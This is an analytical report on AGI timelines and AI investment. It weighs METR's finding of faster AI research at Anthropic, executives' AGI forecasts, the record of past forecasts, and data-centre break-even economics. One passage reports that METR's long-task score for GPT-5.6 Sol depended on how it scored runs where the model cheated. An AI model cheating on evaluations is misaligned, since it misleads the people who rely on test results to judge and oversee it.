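The 2027 date depends on the feedback loop in the model's fifth step. The most influential recent evidence for the loop is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Four researchers spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data for the assessment.

thezvi, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, quotes the main findings. Since October 2025, Anthropic's scores on an index of benchmarks have risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. Taking all its evidence together, METR estimates that Anthropic's models are improving about twice as fast on well-specified tasks, though 1.3 or three times would not surprise it. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute is not the cause. It also found no bottleneck likely to stop progress in the next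 12 months, but its view of the bottlenecks changed several times during the study.

METR attributes about 80% of the current speed-up to Anthropic's use of AI, according to 80,000 Hours' *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?*. Outsiders can't check this properly because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR found most informative.

The remaining benchmark scores can be interpreted in other ways. The philosopher Toby Ord argues that Claude Mythos came from an unusually large training run, which tends to bring a one-off jump. Allowing for that jump reduces the speed-up to about 1.4 times. The AI safety researcher Buck Shlegeris replies that the scores were just the part of METR's evidence that Anthropic let it publish, and were never its main evidence. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of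 the acceleration.

Anthropic was also catching up with its rivals for some of this time, so its speed-up may be larger than the whole industry's. OpenAI found only a small increase in its rate of progress on a similar measure, according to Mother Jones. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, found a clear acceleration across several measures, which seems to coincide with the arrival of reasoning models in 2024. But a better training method can speed up progress without any feedback loop. These measures also lean towards programming and mathematics.

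The loop would be stronger if AI could do research without people. METR heard at Anthropic that AI speeds up research mainly by assisting people, but it saw some signs that fully autonomous work will soon play a larger part, according to findings quoted by thezvi. 80,000 Hours reports Anthropic figures showing that the share of the company's research work that Claude did from start to finish rose from almost zero earlier in 2026 to about a quarter by August, with people still supervising.

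AI doesn't have to run whole projects alone to double the pace of research. Suppose it does a share *a* of the work instantly, while people do the rest at their usual pace. Research then goes 1/(1 − *a*) times as fast. Doubling the pace requires AI to do half the work, which could be mostly coding and running experiments. A tenfold speed-up, like the one in Gan's example, requires AI to do 90%, which would probably include much of the inventing.

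OpenAI's agents are still far from 90%. They succeeded at 79% of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 35% of tasks that involved launching them and 25% of tasks that involved writing code to run finished models. TechRadar's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* adds that the agents still struggle with research judgement and planning experiments. AI is very likely speeding up AI research, but the public evidence doesn't show that each round of improvement will come faster than the last, which an intelligence explosion would require.

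### Compute growth and the forecasts that help pay for it

In their April 2026 review of forecasting methods, Sarma and colleagues cover surveys, prediction markets, models based on compute, and extrapolated trends. Estimates from all of these have generally moved earlier, and they consider this shared shift stronger evidence because they treat the methods as independent. But the methods are not fully independent, because the AI Futures Model uses METR's time horizons, and survey respondents and market traders can see them too. An error in METR's measurements could therefore affect all of the estimates.

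The methods also share a more basic weakness. Nobody can check a forecast of AGI until AGI arrives or the forecast date passes, though forecasts of smaller milestones do have a record by now. Sarma and colleagues add that leading benchmarks often stop being useful within two years, as AI models reach the top scores, and that influential models lack independent checks. They recommend choosing in advance which events would force a rethink, such as AI completing software projects of several weeks on its own. On METR's trend, tasks that take two weeks (80 working hours) come within reach in May 2027.

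Trend forecasts assume that compute will keep growing, but that growth depends on investment, and investment depends partly on the forecasts. The Indian Express' *How do you measure an AI boom?* describes Wall Street investors studying METR's chart closely while companies spend hundreds of billions of dollars on data centres and chips, hoping to keep the trend rising. Sarma and colleagues count this spending as evidence in its own right because they see it as "informed bets by actors with skin in the game". But if the companies based their bets on the trend, an investor who treats the trend and the spending as separate evidence is counting the trend twice.

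Under Gan's equation, the progress in the 18-month example would take about 32 months if compute stayed at its starting level, and about 22 and a half months if compute grew at half the assumed rate. If compute stopped growing before the automated coder was developed, the delay would probably be longer, because AI would be contributing less to the research.

Using AI to speed up research also requires chips. In October, OpenAI's median researcher used $2,400 worth of AI a day at list prices, and a researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth.

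Income from customers makes the circle less fragile. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, calculates that the leading AI companies' combined revenue, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024 and 4.7-fold in 2025, then at an eightfold annual rate in early 2026. The companies can spend this revenue on more compute whatever anyone believes about AGI. But Gan cites one leading laboratory's 2026 accounts, in which at least 73% of compute spending was not for serving paying customers. Investors who expect future gains still have to fund much of that spending.

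A forecast for an investment case should include the chance that funding slows. Suppose, for illustration, that AGI within five years has a 30% chance if compute keeps growing and a 10% chance if it doesn't, and that continued growth is 60% likely. The overall chance is 22%. But if funding slows and compute stops growing, the chance falls to 10%, and a data centre owner would probably face falling rents at the same time.

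## What company leaders predict

The executives who decide how much compute to build also forecast AGI in public. Some have seen results from models that outsiders can't use, and nearly all gain or lose money depending on what investors believe. Headlines often pair the estimate of roughly even odds within three years from Amodei at Anthropic with the 0 to 1% from Arvind Krishna, the chief executive of IBM.

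### What they forecast

In *We are near the end of the exponential*, a podcast interview from February 2026, Patel asked Amodei when AI would be as useful as a video editor with six months in the job. Amodei answered that the "country of geniuses" could do that work, and that he had a 50/50 hunch it would arrive in one to two years, or maybe one to three. He first put the chance of it arriving within ten years at 90%. He attributed half of the remaining 10% to disasters, such as an invasion of Taiwan that destroys the chip factories, and half to tasks whose results are hard to check, such as planning a mission to Mars. He later gave the ten-year figure as "99%, 95%".

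A 50% chance of AGI within three years and a 90% chance within ten are both consistent with a constant chance of about 21% each year that AGI arrives if it hasn't already. At that rate, the chance within five years is 68%. If the ten-year chance is 95% instead, the same method gives a five-year chance of 78%. The typical LEAP expert's five-year chance is about 6%, although LEAP's definition, unlike Amodei's, requires AGI to be on sale.

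In a December 2025 interview on The Verge's podcast Decoder, IBM CEO Arvind Krishna gave odds of 0 to 1% that "the current set of known technologies gets us to AGI" (*Why IBM CEO Arvind Krishna is still hiring humans*). He didn't give a date or define AGI.

Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, previously predicted AGI by 2030, according to TechSpot (2026). When OpenAI launched its GPT-6 Astra model on 3 September 2026, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters he thought the company had reached AGI, but left readers to decide for themselves. Three days later Jensen Huang, the chief executive of the chipmaker Nvidia, wrote that "AGI has arrived". The Next Web's *Jensen Huang says AGI has arrived, and 400,000 more GPUs are coming* (2026) notes that Huang did not define the term.

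Huang had already said in March that AGI had been achieved. Kahn (2026) used the remark in *Nvidia’s Jensen Huang says ‘We’ve achieved AGI.’* to show how little agreement there is about the term. According to Roytburg (2026), in *AGI is here, Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang has declared*, Huang did define it that time, as the ability to create a $1 billion company.

| Leader and date | Event | Chance | By when |
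|---|---|---|---|
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | About 50% | One to three years |
| Amodei, February 2026 | "Country of geniuses" | 90%, then 95% or more | Ten years |
| Krishna, December 2025 | AGI from current technologies | 0 to 1% | No date |
| Altman, before September 2026 | AGI | None given | 2030 |
| Brockman, September 2026 | AI generally smarter than humans | None given | Probably already here |
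| Huang, March 2026 | AI that can create a $1 billion company | Stated as fact | Already here |
| Huang, September 2026 | AGI, undefined | Stated as fact | Already here |

Amodei had told Patel a month before Huang's March announcement that AI was not "basically at AGI". He said everyone in Washington would know if the country of geniuses existed. Astra doesn't clearly pass Huang's March test. The analyst Gil Luria told Roytburg that the test remains hypothetical until one person with a model, or an AI agent alone, builds a billion-dollar business. ARC Prize, which runs one of the benchmarks OpenAI cited at the launch, scored Astra at 99.9% with OpenAI's supporting software and 62.7% with the standard set-up, and said it was not claiming AGI.

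### A route and a date

Krishna's 1% estimate is about reaching AGI with current technology, while Amodei's number is about when AGI will arrive. Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025), in *IBM CEO warns there’s ‘no way’ hyperscalers like Google and Amazon will*, includes Krishna's condition about current technology, but readers who remember only the 1% will forget it.

To compare the two, split the chance of AGI within five years into two parts:

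chance of AGI = chance by current methods + chance by a route that needs something new

Krishna's figure applies only to the first part. For the second, he thinks AGI may come from fusing language models with "hard knowledge" accumulated over thousands of years, though even then he is "a maybe". Suppose, with invented numbers, that there is a 25% chance someone finds the missing piece within five years, and a 40% chance that it then produces AGI in the time left. That adds about 10 percentage points, bringing the total to about 11%. An investor could therefore accept Krishna's 1% and still be more optimistic than the typical LEAP expert.

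Amodei told Patel that existing methods "may just be enough" for the country of geniuses, so he could not easily accept an estimate that gives them only a 1% chance. By existing methods he meant training on huge amounts of text, then reinforcement learning (practice on tasks with rewards), plus what a model picks up from the material in front of it.

The two also disagree about how soon a missing piece would be found. Amodei's main candidate is continual learning, in which a model keeps learning on the job as an employee does. He saw a good chance that AI companies would solve it within a year or two, and doubted that it was essential. Williams reports in *Trillions in AI spend, “Near Zero” Odds of AGI from Today’s Tech* that Krishna thinks the next breakthrough is more likely to come from academia and national laboratories. Krishna compared the current situation to 2016, when nobody could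 have predicted today's language models.

Krishna and Amodei might still disagree about whether AGI required a new technology even after it arrived. If a language model with continual learning reached AGI, Krishna could call continual learning a new technology and Amodei could call it an extension of existing methods, but the distinction would not matter to a data-centre owner.

Amodei and Krishna also disagree about who will gain most from today's kind of AI, which should matter more to the owner than their disagreement about AGI. Both men expect it to be worth trillions of dollars, but Amodei was talking about revenue for AI companies and Krishna about productivity for their customers. In Masters of Scale's *IBM's $10 billion bet on what comes after AI*, an interview from June 2026, Krishna predicted that the largest models would become commodities within about one to three years, with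 very little cost to switch between them. If so, customers would keep most of the gain. This view of prices, along with his estimate that the world's planned data centres would cost $8 trillion, explains more of his doubts about the spending than his 1% estimate does.

### Have they changed their minds?

Neither man appears to have published a new probability. Krishna's latest forecast, from November 2026, is about open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. EconoTimes' *IBM CEO Says Open-Weight Models Could Handle 80% of All Tokens* (2026) reports that he expects them to process 80% of all tokens (the fragments of text that models read and write) within three to five years.

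Amodei has restated his forecast for powerful AI several times. In *The Adolescence of Technology*, an essay from January 2026, he wrote that it could be "as little as 1–2 years away", or considerably further out. In June he wrote that it was likely if the trend of better results from more computing power continued for "only a year or two longer". The two statements don't match exactly, but both use a window of one to two years, so the predicted date slipped slightly, by about five months, between January and June.

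His tone changed again in September. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) wrote that AI had been advancing "drastically fast" since roughly the summer, and called for companies to slow down. He hoped a slowdown might provide "an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. Altman agreed that the industry needed to pace itself. Investors now have to consider that the companies may be able to reach AGI by some date but choose not to.

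### Where the numbers come from

These predictions are personal judgements, and none of the leaders has shown a calculation to support them. Amodei bases his on a belief he has held since 2017, that computing power, data and training time matter far more than new techniques. He says that reinforcement learning now improves with scale in the same steady way as the earlier stage of training. He reasons that models have gone from the level of a bright school student to that of a professional in some fields, so a few more years should take them past people at nearly everything. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) quotes him as saying that this depends on the exponential trend continuing, "which is not certain".

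Amodei also has evidence from inside Anthropic. In February he estimated that AI coding models made the company's work 15% to 20% faster overall, up from perhaps 5% six months earlier, and said that some of its engineers no longer wrote any code. Patel was sceptical and cited a study in which experienced programmers felt more productive with AI but got about 20% less done. Amodei replied that Anthropic was under too much commercial pressure to fool itself. That is a weak argument, because many companies have fooled themselves under such pressure, but METR's assessment in October supported the claim that AI was speeding up Anthropic's research.

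Amodei also cites Anthropic's revenue, which grew from nothing to $100 million in 2023, then to $1 billion in 2024 and $9 billion to $10 billion in 2025. This growth is good evidence that customers adopt useful AI quickly, but weaker evidence that AGI is close, because revenue can grow tenfold when many customers start paying for an existing skill, such as coding.

Krishna argues that language models are statistical and lack a deterministic part that handles established knowledge. He sees AI progressing by adding technologies. Machine learning still runs thermostats, and he expects language models to remain in use alongside whatever comes next. His argument is a sensible reason for some doubt, but it doesn't justify an estimate as low as 1%. He told Decoder that he suspected there was something beyond language models but didn't know. Krishna left almost no room for being wrong about what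 current methods can do, whereas Amodei allowed at least a few percentage points for surprises even in his ten-year forecast.

He was more careful about quantum computers, which IBM is building. He gave a 20% or 30% chance of something remarkable within three and a half years, much higher odds within four, and very high odds within five. IBM doesn't train the largest language models, so he has less direct evidence about them.

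Some evidence since December has gone against Krishna. Amodei's January essay cites a METR time horizon of about four hours for one of Anthropic's models, and public models now reach up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks. If progress this fast was five times as likely if current methods lead to AGI as if they don't, someone who gave them a 1% chance of leading to AGI should now give them about 5%. Krishna could fairly object that these are mostly software tasks with checkable answers, and that he never doubted language models were useful for those.

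### Who gains from which forecast

Anthropic raised money on the expectation of very powerful AI. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, notes that the company was preparing to go public while boasting of a potential $30 trillion market. Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* describes the same tension at Elon Musk's xAI, which raised $20 billion to build faster while Musk backed the call to slow down.

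Nvidia's financial interest is simpler. According to The Next Web, it invested $30 billion in OpenAI in February and holds $99 billion of shares in its customers. Huang was replying to the head of Crusoe, which built OpenAI's campus in Abilene, Texas, and had been raising about $3 billion.

IBM would rather customers used smaller AI models than the largest ones. It sells hybrid cloud, which combines rented computing with a customer's own machines, and its chief executive, Arvind Krishna, says that smaller models cost a hundredth as much to run as the largest. In Fortune (2025), he argued for small, open models and rejected the idea that AGI was near. IBM has also been losing business to the AI boom. *IBM Sinks Most Since 2000 as Anthropic Touts COBOL Modernization* (Vlastelica, 2026) reports that IBM's shares fell 13% in one day in February 2026 after Anthropic promoted a tool for modernising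 COBOL, an old programming language that runs mostly on IBM mainframes. In July they fell by as much as 26% after IBM admitted that customers' changing priorities had hurt its main business. *This "will rattle many* (Axios, 2026) links that fall to companies moving their budgets from conventional software to AI tokens and data centres.

IBM has interests on both sides, though. Its own AI business brought in more than $4 billion a year by early 2026, according to Millward (2026), in *In The Age Of AI, ‘Who Do You Want To Trust?’*. Krishna also held his view before the worst of the share price falls. Morgan (2025), in *IBM’s CEO Says GenAI Is Great For Enterprise*, suggests that his view could be read as sour grapes or as mature judgment, and both could be true.

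A leader with a motive to make a forecast might have made it whatever the facts were, so it should change a listener's mind less, even though it may be right. Suppose an investor thinks there is a 15% chance of AGI within five years. If Amodei was 1.5 times as likely to make his forecast if AGI is coming in that time than if it isn't, the investor should move to 21%. If Krishna was only 0.8 times as likely to express his doubts if AGI is coming, hearing both men should move the investor to about 17%. The ratios are guesses, but forecasts from people with known views and large stakes will rarely justify a big change. They also don't justify a change in the opposite direction, so it would be a mistake to hear Huang announce AGI and conclude that it must be far off.

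Exaggeration also has drawbacks. Anyone can check a dated forecast once the date passes, and Amodei spent part of the February interview explaining what he had meant by an earlier forecast about code. He acknowledges that Anthropic's warnings get it accused of hype, and they also invite regulation of its own products. The drawbacks are smaller for a claim with no date or definition, such as Huang's.

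### Information, spending plans and promotion

A leader's statement is more likely to reflect private information if it is specific, if outsiders can check it later, and if part of it goes against the speaker's interests. Amodei's doubt about tasks that are hard to check meets the last condition, since investors would prefer not to hear it. An essay that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published on the day of Huang's post also meets it. The Next Web reports that Pachocki, whose team produced Astra, called for extreme caution and expected voluntary slowdowns to become common. Pachocki also knows the model more directly than Huang, who mainly knows how many chips it took.

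A company's actions also help show whether its leaders believe their forecasts. In November, Amodei (2026) announced in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* that Anthropic had delayed training its next model by at least six weeks. A company that talked about fast progress only to attract money would have little reason to do that. But Anthropic gave up little by waiting, and Karpf's point that it was already winning the race suggests that a short delay would harm it less than it would harm its rivals.

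Spending plans are useful even if the forecast behind them is wrong. Huang wrote in his post that 400,000 more chips would come online next, which matters to suppliers of power and buildings, though he didn't say when or who would pay. Nvidia's guidance was firmer. It had just reported quarterly revenue of $96 billion and expected $108 billion in the next quarter. Leaders can also order much less compute than their forecasts would suggest. Amodei told Patel that he would not buy compute as if his hunch were certain, because being wrong by a year could bankrupt his company.

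Investors seem to have treated Huang's announcement mostly as promotion. Roytburg reports that Nvidia's shares fell 2% on the first trading day after it, while those of the data-centre firm CoreWeave rose 15%. Luria's explanation was that Astra had put OpenAI back in the lead, which helped the companies most dependent on it. One day's prices are weak evidence, but they fit a reaction to news about a customer better than a reaction to news about AGI.

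For an investment case, the leaders' narrower forecasts may be more useful than their AGI odds. Amodei expected AI to handle complete coding jobs within one or two years, and customers already buy AI coding products. Krishna's forecast for open-weight models could matter even more. If 80% of tokens moved to small models that cost a hundredth as much to run, the computing bill for the same number of tokens would fall by 79%, and token use would have to rise to almost five times its previous level to keep total spending on computing the same. Krishna didn't claim that every open-weight model would be that cheap.

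## How accurate recent forecasts have been

Since early 2025, AI has improved faster than most forecasters expected but more slowly than several company leaders promised. The forecasts whose dates have passed are about test scores, revenue and use at work, so investors have to decide how much errors on these smaller questions should change their estimates of when AGI will arrive.

### Eighteen months of forecasts

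The ranking of forecasters that investors are most likely to see is in Todd (2026), *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd, who sits on the LEAP panel, compared forecasts by superforecasters, the public, AI experts, company leaders and himself with what had happened by October 2026. Superforecasters and the public underestimated the pace of progress the most. Experts underestimated it by less, and company leaders slightly overestimated it. Todd's rule of thumb is that whatever the leaders promised within six months took six to 18 months.

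Todd compared individual forecasts with the outcomes and judged how far off they were. He didn't calculate an accuracy score for each group, so the ranking depends partly on which forecasts he picked.

| Question | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath score, end of 2026 | Todd: 32% | 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro score, end of 2026 | Todd: 23% | 53% by the end of 2025 |
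| OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualised revenue, end of 2026 | Superforecasters: $90 billion | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Largest AI company's annualised revenue, September 2026 | *AI 2027*: $38 billion | About $65 billion (Anthropic) |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help, end of 2025 | Most forecasters: 4% | 5.7% |

FrontierMath is a set of extremely hard mathematics problems with answers that a computer can check, and LiveCodeBench Pro tests competitive programming. Todd expected FrontierMath scores to reach 97% in 2030, but AI came close to that score more than three years early. Most panellists were less optimistic than Todd about both tests, so the typical panellist underestimated progress by more.

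He gives two reasons for his errors. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress of the previous year would last, so he often forecast something halfway between the old trend and the new one. He also didn't appreciate that going from 10% to 20% on a test can be as much progress as going from 2% to 4%.

The worst misses were in mathematics. In the December 2024 survey of AI researchers, the median respondent expected AI to solve something like a Millennium Prize Problem (a famous open question with a $1 million reward) in about 2054. AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, according to Todd. Later forecasts weren't much closer. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, the median expert gave a 60% chance that AI would solve such a problem, or substantially help to, by 2040, which is about 6% a year if the yearly chance stays constant. As late as this summer, top human and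 AI forecasters gave a 5% chance for 2026, according to Astral Codex Ten.

Forecasts about the wider economy were more accurate. Todd and most other forecasters expected no large effect on GDP or employment by now, and there hasn't been one. His forecast of $225 billion in revenue for the leading AI companies at the end of 2026 may be too high.

People who already expected fast progress also forecast benchmark scores more accurately. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* covers 421 people, most of whom found the survey through a newsletter or on X. Half of them expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030. Their median forecast for the best FrontierMath score at the end of 2025 was 40%, and the actual figure was 40.7%. Their forecasts were nearly right for a test of machine-learning research, too low for cybersecurity and computer use, and too high for fixing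 software bugs. But even this group expected OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI to have a combined annualised revenue of only $16 billion, and it reached $30.4 billion. Part of that error came from an out-of-date starting figure in the survey.

### The panel's time-horizon forecast

In its spring survey, the Forecasting Research Institute asked LEAP panellists to forecast the longest time horizon at 80% success that any model would reach by the end of 2026. The best result was 1.5 hours when the survey opened on 20 April. The median expert forecast 3.4 hours, the median superforecaster 3.5 and the median member of the public 3. On 8 May, three days before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3.1 hours for Claude Mythos Preview. Naam's rough figure for the same model was four hours.

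Growth from 1.5 to 3.4 hours in just over eight months means a doubling about every seven months, which is close to METR's average over its whole record. At the faster rate METR has measured since 2023, the forecast would have been nearly six hours, which is what Todd predicted. The panellists were also working from an old number, because a better model existed before METR published its score.

The longer-term forecasts look less accurate. The median expert expected AI to complete eight-hour tasks with 80% success by 2030, and the median superforecaster expected this by 2028. Starting from the May result, AI would reach that level in about February 2027 even at the slowest of METR's doubling times.

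These questions may be hard to settle, however. METR (2026) found in June that its result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol depended heavily on how it treated runs in which the model had cheated. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) gives a horizon of 11.3 hours if those runs count as failures and more than 270 hours if they count as successes. The difference is about 4.6 doublings, or roughly 16.5 months of progress at METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. METR considers its test unreliable at the higher figure, though.

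### The 2022 tournament

Superforecasters also did worse than experts on AI in an older and more formal test. The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament brought together 169 superforecasters and specialists in 2022 and asked them 172 questions about AI, climate change, nuclear war and pandemics. By mid-2025, 38 of the questions had answers. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities that each group had assigned to what happened in AI:

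| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition mathematics) | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions in many subjects) | 25% | 7.2% |
| Score reached on QuALITY (understanding long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% |
| Gold-medal result at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% |
| Average | 24.6% | 9.7% |

Across all 38 questions, the two groups were about equally accurate. The typical member of each group did not beat either of two simple rules, assuming no change or extending the current trend. The choice of questions somewhat favored these rules, because many questions concerned unlikely events or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than the typical member's, but it still didn't beat extending the trend.

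The same people were too optimistic about climate technology. Superforecasters expected clean hydrogen to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024 and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also overestimated, by a factor of at least 30, how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. So the tournament's results don't support a general rule that careful forecasters underestimate new technology.

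Superforecasters gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm that AGI exists by 2030, and experts gave 9%. That question is still unresolved. The experts did better on AI, but that may not be a good reason for an investor to use their 9% and discard the 1%, because the institute found no correlation between people's accuracy on the short-range questions and their views on long-term risks. Similarly, in Epoch AI's survey, people who expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030 forecast the 2025 questions about as well as those who expected it later.

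### Company leaders' predictions

Todd judges company leaders mildly, but some of their best-known predictions have failed. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) had graded five prominent forecasts by September, and only one had come true, the gold medal at the Mathematical Olympiad. Company leaders made three of the four failed forecasts. Amodei had predicted that AI would write 90% of code by 2025, Musk that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and Altman that AI agents would join the workforce that year.

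Intelligibberish's *AI Prediction Scorecard* (2026) quotes Altman as saying that "we may see the first AI agents join the workforce" and materially change what companies produce. Intelligibberish gave him four out of ten because agents did arrive but made no such difference at scale. That score depends heavily on the grader, since strictly speaking a forecast that something "may" happen can't fail.

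Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, made one forecast that clearly failed and one that clearly succeeded. In April 2025, according to Straight Arrow News' *Former Google CEO predicts AI will replace most programmers in a year*, he said that AI would replace the vast majority of programmers within a year, which did not happen. Todd notes that three months later Schmidt was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthrough in mathematics, a forecast that the AI critic Gary Marcus called "pure fantasy".

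The Ledger and Todd disagree mainly because the Ledger counts a prediction that comes true eight months late as a failure, while Todd counts it as a near miss. The Ledger also collects the most prominent predictions, which are likely to be the boldest. Forecasters who choose testable questions and grade themselves every year do better. The State of AI Report, an annual review of the field, counts 33 hits, 13 partial hits and 23 misses among its 69 forecasts from 2018 to 2025.

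The most relevant leader's forecast is only now reaching its target date. Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* quotes Anthropic's March 2025 advice to the White House, in which the company said it expected "powerful AI systems" (Amodei's "country of geniuses") to emerge in late 2026 or early 2027. In June 2026, Amodei said such AI was likely if the trend held for another year or two, which implies that Anthropic's forecast will be at least a few months late.

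### From missed benchmarks to a chance of AGI

Forecasters who underestimate test scores and revenue have probably underestimated the pace of AI progress. That is a reason to expect AGI sooner than they do, but it doesn't show how well calibrated their AGI forecasts are. A forecaster is well calibrated if, for example, about a tenth of the events she calls 10% likely happen. Checking that takes many events, and the arrival of AGI is only one. A forecaster could also be wrong about the speed of progress but right that the tests don't measure something AGI needs. Hanania, in *AI Is Looking More and More Like a Normal Technology*, accepts that people who predicted rapid improvement were correct, and asks where the growth and job losses are.

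How accurate forecasts appear also depends on which questions are checked. People write forecasting questions about things they can measure, and AI companies train their models on many of the same things. Planned Obsolescence concluded that progress in language models surprised most experts in 2022 and 2023. But Asterisk's *Through a Glass Darkly* checked 32 milestones from the 2016 survey of AI researchers, including some far from language modeling, such as folding laundry, and judged the forecasts "just right" after six years.

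The misses are also not independent. Suppose the four AI outcomes in the tournament had nothing to do with one another. The chance that superforecasters gave to all four is then

0.093 × 0.072 × 0.201 × 0.023 ≈ 0.00003,

or about 1 in 32,000, which would be a terrible failure. Now suppose that one cause, fast progress in language models, produced them all, so that the least likely outcome never happens without the other three. The chance of all four is then 2.3%, or 1 in 43. For the experts, the same two calculations give about 1 in 500 and 1 in 12. The case for trusting experts over superforecasters on AI is therefore 65 to 1 if the questions are independent, but less than 4 to 1 if they overlap completely. The truth is probably much nearer the second figure.

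Astral Codex Ten describes a disagreement among forecasting specialists about why recent forecasts underestimated the speed of AI progress. Some think the past four years were one large correlated failure, which even good forecasters suffer occasionally, and expect later forecasts to do better. Others suspect that the usual method of starting from how often similar things happened in the past doesn't work for AI. If they are right, forecasters will keep underestimating the speed of progress.

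### How far to correct

The direction of the correction is fairly clear. An investor should raise the panel's near-term chance of AGI and push the company leaders' dates back. The size is another matter. One way to adjust the panel's roughly 6% over five years is to assume that AI moves through its expected path faster, so that five years contain seven and a half or 20 years of the progress the panel expected. The past offers several candidates for the multiple:

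| Pace compared with the forecast | A recent case of about this size | Corrected chance of AGI within five years |
|---|---|---|
| The same | Machine-learning research test, 2025 | 6% |
| 1.5 times as fast | AI company revenue, 2025 | 9% |
| Four times as fast | FrontierMath, 2025–26 | 33% |

These cases come from different forecasters, and nothing in them shows which one AGI would resemble most.

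It is also unclear how to adjust the leaders' forecasts. Todd's rule is that what they said would take six months took six to 18. This could mean that their predictions come true up to a year late or that they take up to three times as long, which are the same for a six-month forecast. Amodei's odds from February imply a 68% chance within five years. A year's delay lowers that to 60%, while tripling the time lowers it to 32%.

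The largest corrections would bring both the panel's forecast and Amodei's to about one third. This agreement is a coincidence of the examples, so it would be a mistake to treat one third as the answer.

Forecasters may also have corrected themselves already. Todd says he had fixed both of his errors by the end of 2025 and that his forecasts improved afterwards. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* describes experts moving together towards later dates in 2025 and back to early ones in 2026. Zvi, in *Quickly, There’s No Time*, reports that forecasts moved earlier again after METR's study of Anthropic, and worries that some people have overreacted. An investor who moves one of these new forecasts even earlier because forecasters used to be too slow corrects the same error twice.

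Overconfidence is a better reason to widen the range. In *Forecasting AI 2025 update*, Carlini (2025) asked readers to answer questions about AI with ranges that they were 90% sure would contain the answer. On a question about programming contests, the ranges were so narrow and scattered that no possible answer could fall inside more than half of them, even though readers could have guaranteed being right by answering "between 0 and 100%". Carlini found the same overconfidence on every question, both among people who expected AGI soon and among people who didn't.

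## The break-even probability of an AI investment

An investor who can't determine the probability of near-term AGI can still estimate how high it must be for a particular data centre to be worth building. The answer depends mostly on what the data centre would earn without AGI, and two well-known calculations of those earnings lead to opposite conclusions. IBM's Arvind Krishna sees no way for the industry's plans to be profitable, while three economists at the Bank of Italy find that a new AI data centre pays for itself in about a year.

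### Krishna's $8 trillion

Krishna estimated that a one-gigawatt data centre costs about $80 billion and that the industry plans to build about 100 gigawatts, for a total of about $8 trillion. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports Krishna's conclusion that the owners would need roughly $800 billion of profit a year "just to pay for the interest", which implies an annual return of about 10%.

On his own assumptions, $800 billion is too little. Krishna also said that owners must throw the chips away and refill the building after five years, so they have to recover the $8 trillion as well as earn a return on it. *Boom, Bubble, or Buildout?* (2026), an assessment of whether AI is in a financial bubble, sets out a fuller condition for one year's revenue:

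revenue ≥ capex / useful life + running costs + cost of capital × capital invested

Krishna's $800 billion is the last term alone. A level annual payment that recovers the capital over five years and earns 10% on whatever is still outstanding comes to

$8 trillion × 0.10 / (1 − 1.10⁻⁵) ≈ $2.1 trillion a year,

before any running costs.

However, much of a data centre lasts longer than five years. Carpinelli and colleagues attribute 67% of the total cost to the server rack, 12% to electrical systems, 8% to cooling, 5% to the building and 3% to land. If a third of the $8 trillion lasts 20 years, the annual payment falls to about $1.7 trillion. It is unclear how much of Krishna's figure covers these longer-lasting parts. Business Chief's *IBM CEO* reports that he said it takes $80 billion to fill up a one-gigawatt data centre. This could mean the equipment alone, but Morgan took the figure to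 include construction.

Computing also keeps getting cheaper, so replacement chips should cost less for the same work. That helps an owner who is about to replace its chips, but hurts one whose chips are three years old, because newer chips push down the rent on older ones. Suppose rents fall by 30% a year. A chip that costs $100 must then earn about $45 in its first year and $11 in its fifth, instead of $26 every year. *Capital Efficiency, Isolation, Risk, and Ruin in Generative AI Inference Serving Infrastructure* (St. Amant, Parayil and colleagues, 2026) describes the same pressure from inside Microsoft, where costs must fall at least as fast as the price of a given level of AI to keep returns steady. An owner can't lower the price it paid for its chips, but it can get more work out of them. The Microsoft team handled the same traffic with about half as many chips by sorting requests by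 length.

The 100 gigawatts is the weakest number in the calculation. Quiroz-Gutierrez cites a 2025 Goldman Sachs estimate that the world's data centres used about 55 gigawatts, of which less than 8 gigawatts (14%) was for AI. The median LEAP expert expects all large data centres to reach only 92 gigawatts by the end of 2030. Krishna was adding up announced plans, many of which companies can drop at little cost.

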